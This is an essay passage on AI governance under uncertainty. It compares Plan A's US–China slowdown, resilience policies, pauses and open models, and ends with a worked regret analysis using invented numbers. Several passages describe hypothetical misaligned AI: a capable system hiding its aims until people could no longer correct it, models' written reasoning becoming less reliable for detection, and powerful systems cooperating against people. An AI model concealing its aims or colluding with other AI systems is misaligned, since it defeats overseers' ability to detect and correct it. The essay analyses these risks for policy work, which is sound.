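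In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise governments to prefer policies that are acceptable to people with different values and that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI and joint studies by researchers who disagree. Most of their other recommendations are forms of resilience, such as early warning systems, technical experts in government and a healthy free press, which they call "no regret" policies. They also favour open models, which anyone can download and run, and having several regulators instead of one. Because these two measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, they advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

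In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain what makes a measure drastic. It is more drastic if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The agency Amodei wants, which could block a release, would be fairly drastic by this standard. It would often act before any harm and would restrict the developer instead of the criminal, though Congress could create it by an ordinary law. Requiring companies to admit outside evaluators would be much milder.

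Kapoor and Narayanan object on practical grounds that drastic measures would gain little time. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, and even with that bottleneck, limiting their spread took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and think open models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, and then ordinary customers' access to AI companies' own models. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way, and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

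This is a better argument against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones. In a sudden transition, a few months of delay could be very valuable if hospitals used them to repair their computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders that time. They also concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

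Resilience, their own remedy, has a poor record too. It requires many agencies to get funding, share information and work together, and they admit that the US federal government is bad at this. When they wrote the essay, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support.

### A slowdown agreed with China

The AI Futures Project thinks drastic measures are necessary because it expects to have far less time. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario of what it would like to happen instead. *AI 2040*, the announcement, describes Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction. In Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

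Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, explained its principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow if AI took over AI research. Developers should publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that no small group controls the best AI. It should also be possible to undo the growth in computing power if the agreement collapses, because otherwise a new race could start with ten or a hundred times as much as the old one. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one idea, which is for each country to build its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war, with American ones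 in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

The plan assumes that each country would cheat if it could. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how they would check on each other in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few factories can make AI chips, so the two governments would control the supply of new ones. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. Companies would keep training models there, up to a ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

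The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on software. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the rate that Stix and colleagues used, then after four years the hidden chips could do

0.015 × 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2

times as much as a country's whole stock can do today. A secret project might need much more than that, so the estimate could still be right. But it seems to require that algorithms improve more slowly under the agreement or that the secret project can't get the new ones. It would be hard to keep them from it if developers published their research.

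Alexander also warns against going too slowly, because such agreements tend to break down. The arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes more of this risk by proposing to wait, potentially for decades, until people know how to build a superintelligence safely. It includes a draft treaty, but accepts that governments won't adopt it any time soon and suggests reaching it in stages.

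Even the slowdown in Plan A would not be a quiet transition. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs, the economy would be roughly doubling every year, and everyone would receive a dividend from AI.

Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they adopted it. He also recommends steps that the United States could take alone, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting research to 20 percent of a company's computing power, with the rest serving customers. The limit on research would suit a transition that begins out of sight, because it would restrict a company that used its best AI mainly to build better AI.

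These policies would still matter if AI brought only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, though Alexander writes that in that case "none of this really matters one way or the other". The ceiling might never stop anyone, but two governments would still be deciding who could have AI chips. A university that couldn't get a licence would lose out, and so would its patients if it wanted the chips to look for a drug.

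### Preparations that can't wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines when it would be a mistake for a government that expects much more capable AI to leave the preparation to that AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do.

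Institutions would not speed up to match faster technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with its actual technological change, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

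A superintelligence that shared human aims could solve many of the resulting problems, but some would arise before it existed, and some solutions would be possible only beforehand. For example, countries might agree to share the benefits of AGI while none of them knows who will build it first, but the country that did would have less reason to agree afterwards.

A ministry could decide what to postpone by asking which parts of a task better AI would shorten. AI may soon write an emergency plan in minutes, so the ministry needn't perfect the wording now. AI can't give staff a year's experience in a day or bring forward an election, so training officials and changing the law have to start earlier. A quiet transition would let the ministry postpone more of the technical work, because increasingly capable systems would be available for years before the hardest decisions. But it wouldn't let people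 postpone anything that relies on their bargaining power, which could shrink during those years if fears about gradual disempowerment are justified.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they still want data centres and chip production to be spread across democratic countries and many parties to have access to the best AI. A person can therefore expect sudden change and still oppose concentrating AI in a few hands.

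### Whether a warning would come

These policies differ largely because their supporters expect different amounts of warning. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan nearly identified the exact point of disagreement. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. He therefore expected its effects to be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra feared that the companies would use AI mostly to develop better AI and chips. The companies would sell enough to keep going but wouldn't bother to perfect a personal assistant, because perfecting one would be much easier once the research was finished. The public would then encounter a far more capable system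 without having had time to get used to weaker ones.

If Cotra was right, a sudden transition could look like a quiet one at first. Three years with few changes in offices and shops would not surprise Narayanan, who would expect AI to spread slowly, or Cotra, who would suspect that companies were using it elsewhere. An official could tell the two transitions apart only with information from inside the companies.

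Cotra also thought that she and Narayanan were answering different questions. Narayanan was mostly talking about how long it would take to automate every job, including those in the most cautious hospitals and law firms. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, which might be among people who ignore regulations. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this in the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore protects well against sudden unemployment but not against sudden attacks.

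To find out what would change Narayanan's mind, Cotra asked him to imagine a trial showing that AI could teach random high school students to make smallpox. He said better testing should reveal such a danger earlier, and that he would rather control the materials the students needed than pause AI. She asked what he would do if the first trial showed this. He accepted that some kind of pause might then be justified, provided the evidence was compelling and open models were not competitive with the best ones. If open models were competitive, a pause would not keep the ability from attackers.

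Neither of them resolved a difficulty with that condition. To be able to pause in 2027, a government might have had to restrict open models in 2025, before it had the evidence. Cotra found this confusing because open models also let outsiders study AI without a company's permission. Narayanan doubted that the restriction would be justified, and thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom in order to prevent speculative harm. He pointed out that even SB 1047, a relatively weak Californian safety bill, had united companies protecting their interests and scholars who objected on principle in opposition to it.

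He compared acting without any measurable warning sign to taking costly measures because aliens might land tomorrow, though he said only the structure of the argument was similar. The comparison was already weak, because companies were openly trying to build what Cotra feared, which has no parallel in the alien case. But his worry about legitimacy doesn't depend on the comparison. People who doubt a danger are more willing to obey a rule if someone can show them what evidence would bring it into force and what would end it.

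In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave a deeper reason to doubt that a warning would come. A very capable AI with bad aims might realise that people would correct it and hide those aims until it no longer had to. Developers learn from failures they can see, as OpenAI did from the attack on Hugging Face, but in this case they would see no failure. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a system and better AI helps to detect deception. They may be right in the long run, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on its models' written reasoning, which suggests that detection is not currently keeping up.

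Cotra then proposed measuring whether AI was doing the work of team leaders, choosing suppliers and moving large sums of money inside an AI company, using internal trials and records that outsiders could see. Narayanan said that finding this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He supported this transparency, and asked why anyone would argue for restricting open models if they couldn't even achieve this lighter measure. Cotra agreed that measurement and transparency could help show which of them was right. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could begin to supply such evidence, but they are there because the companies invited them.

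### What both sides support

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agree. Two of the five and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of the article.

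The list depends on what it calls strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and cheaper. Both sides expected AI to be a fairly normal technology until then, with firms handing over tasks gradually. They also agreed that things would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, so they largely disagree about whether that will happen. The three people on the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

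Although they disagree about the long run, they shared some forecasts for the next few years, and some of these have done better than others. They thought AI could master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, which Astra came very close to mastering in 2026 with OpenAI's own features switched on. They wouldn't have been surprised if AI still failed at simple errands in 2029, and Halperin's three hours with his playlists fit that. But they also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If the proof holds, Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis makes this look doubtful, although a mathematician worked with it.

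Their agreement on policy depends little on these forecasts. Among other points listed in Asterisk, they agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave according to people's values and expectations, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that current AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, and whistleblowers to have better protection. They think the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too. They want governments to employ people who understand the technology and to watch for secret, rapid progress, which they think would be dangerous.

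In the RAND report *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that a polarised debate needs to turn into work on concrete strategies. They say people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control while living alongside it, and that nobody can build the arrangements for this unless rival powers remain stable enough. Yuan (2026), who introduced the report to Chinese readers, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as a threat to human existence. The shared interest Yuan finds most striking is that neither the United States nor China wants to lose its ability to determine its own future.

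These aims are so broad that both camps could accept them and still disagree about which laws to pass. A second RAND report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is a little more specific. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defences against hostile military AI, without trying to win or slow the race to AGI. Participants in a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) disagreed widely about when AGI would come, but thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They would pay more attention to whether AI can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

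### Where the measures conflict

The table compares six measures. Narayanan and Kapoor support the first three, as does the AI Futures Project, but the two groups disagree about the last three.

| Measure | Effect in a quiet transition | Effect in a sudden transition |
|---|---|---|
| Audits inside AI companies | Reveal abilities the public can't see | May give the only early warning |
| Technical experts in government | Help agencies use AI and notice mistakes | Can judge a warning quickly |
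| Keeping AI out of control of critical systems | Keeps officials in practice, at some cost | Limits what a faulty system can damage |
| Open models | Spread power and help defenders | Can't be recalled if they prove dangerous |
| Central control of AI | Gives a few institutions too much power | Makes it easier to act quickly |
| A pause or a ceiling on ability | Delays useful products and research | Gives time to make AI safer |

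Open models are hard to compromise on because a government can lift a ban, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. That is a reason to be careful with the few most capable models, but a poor reason to restrict weaker ones, which are already on computers all over the world. Under Plan A, companies would run their models in monitored data centres, and people in any country could use the best AI but presumably couldn't download it.

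In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argued for letting weaker models spread so that society can practice dealing with the threats they pose. He said that many safety measures work well until they fail completely, whereas people who have dealt with weak versions of a threat develop something like an immune system. If criminals first get a dangerous AI when it is already very powerful, defenders will have no experience with it. Cotra was less sure that this practice would be enough, because defenders would rely on AI to protect them, and many powerful systems with bad aims might cooperate against people.

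The two sides are closer on central control than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025, when they wrote that defending against superintelligence requires a concentration of power. The AI Futures Project also fears that a few chief executives or a president could control the best AI. It would let each country regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator, and would publish research so that others could catch up. But inspectors can enforce Plan A only if two governments control nearly all AI chips, which would itself concentrate a lot of power.

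The benefit of a pause is clearest in a sudden transition, and the harm is clearest in a quiet one. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If development will take several decades anyway, there is no need to slow it down. The people harmed by an unnecessary pause are also easy to overlook, because a patient can't know that a drug would have existed without the pause.

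### A choice between three policies

An example with invented numbers shows how a government might choose a policy without knowing which transition is coming. It can prepare lightly, restrict AI heavily, or combine measurement inside companies with resilience. Losses are on an arbitrary scale and include the cost of the policy. Regret is a policy's loss minus the loss of the best policy for the transition that occurs.

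| Policy | Loss if sudden | Loss if quiet | Regret if sudden | Regret if quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light preparation | 100 | 5 | 80 | 0 |
| Heavy restriction | 20 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Measurement with resilience | 50 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

If *p* is the chance of a sudden transition, the expected losses are

light preparation: 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 95*p*

heavy restriction: 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p*

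measurement with resilience: 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 40*p*

Measurement with resilience beats light preparation when 55*p* is more than 5, which means *p* is above about 9 percent. It beats heavy restriction when 50*p* is less than 20, which means *p* is below 40 percent. A government that thought *p* was somewhere between 10 and 35 percent could choose measurement with resilience without settling on an exact number.

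Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p* even that well. A government can avoid using *p* by choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum is 80 for light preparation, 30 for measurement with resilience, and 25 for heavy restriction, so heavy restriction is narrowly the best choice under this rule.

But the example has so far assumed that the government never changes its policy. Suppose that measurement gives enough warning half the time for the government to switch to heavy restriction before most of the damage occurs. The average loss in a sudden transition then falls to

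0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35.

The maximum regret of measurement with resilience is now 35 − 20 = 15, the lowest of any policy. It would still be the lowest if the warning came in time in only one case in five, because the average loss would be 44 and the regret 24. If the warning comes in time in half of cases, this policy also has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between about 7 and 57 percent.

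The average obscures the case that worries Kokotajlo, in which the AI conceals its aims and no warning comes. The loss in that case is still 50 and the regret is still 30. A government that treated a sudden transition without warning as a separate possibility, and wanted to minimize its worst-case regret, would return to heavy restriction. Cotra and Narayanan's disagreement about warning therefore still affects the choice of policy.

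The example also leaves out false alarms and assumes that restriction works. If the government mistakenly switched to restriction in a quarter of quiet transitions, the expected loss from measurement with resilience in a quiet transition would rise from 10 to 15, and that policy would have the lowest expected loss overall only if *p* was between about 13 and 50 percent. If open models or smuggled chips raised the loss from restriction in a sudden transition from 20 to 26, measurement with resilience would have a smaller maximum regret than restriction (24 against 25), even without any warning.

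The size of the losses matters more than any of this. If a sudden transition could cause human extinction, someone might put the loss under measurement with resilience at 5,000 instead of 50. If restriction still held the loss to 20, it would have the lower expected loss whenever *p* exceeded 0.4 percent. Someone who doubted that restriction would prevent extinction might put both losses at 5,000. No survey or experiment can settle these numbers soon. The numbers also combine harms that many people would refuse to add together, such as deaths, lost income and restrictions on freedom, and they don't show who bears each loss.

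A transition can also be quiet for some people and sudden for others, or start quietly and then speed up. A government would then have to decide several times, and its choices in the quiet years would determine its later options. It could switch to restriction in time only if it already had evidence from inside the companies, a law specifying who may order a pause, and a list of the data centres where large models run. The list would be a mild measure by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard because it restricts nobody by itself, and Kokotajlo also recommends tracking chips as one of the first steps. The law would be more controversial, because a government could also use the power to pause AI to punish a company or favour its rival. A legislature could limit that danger by requiring published evidence before a pause and a legislative vote to extend one beyond, say, 90 days.
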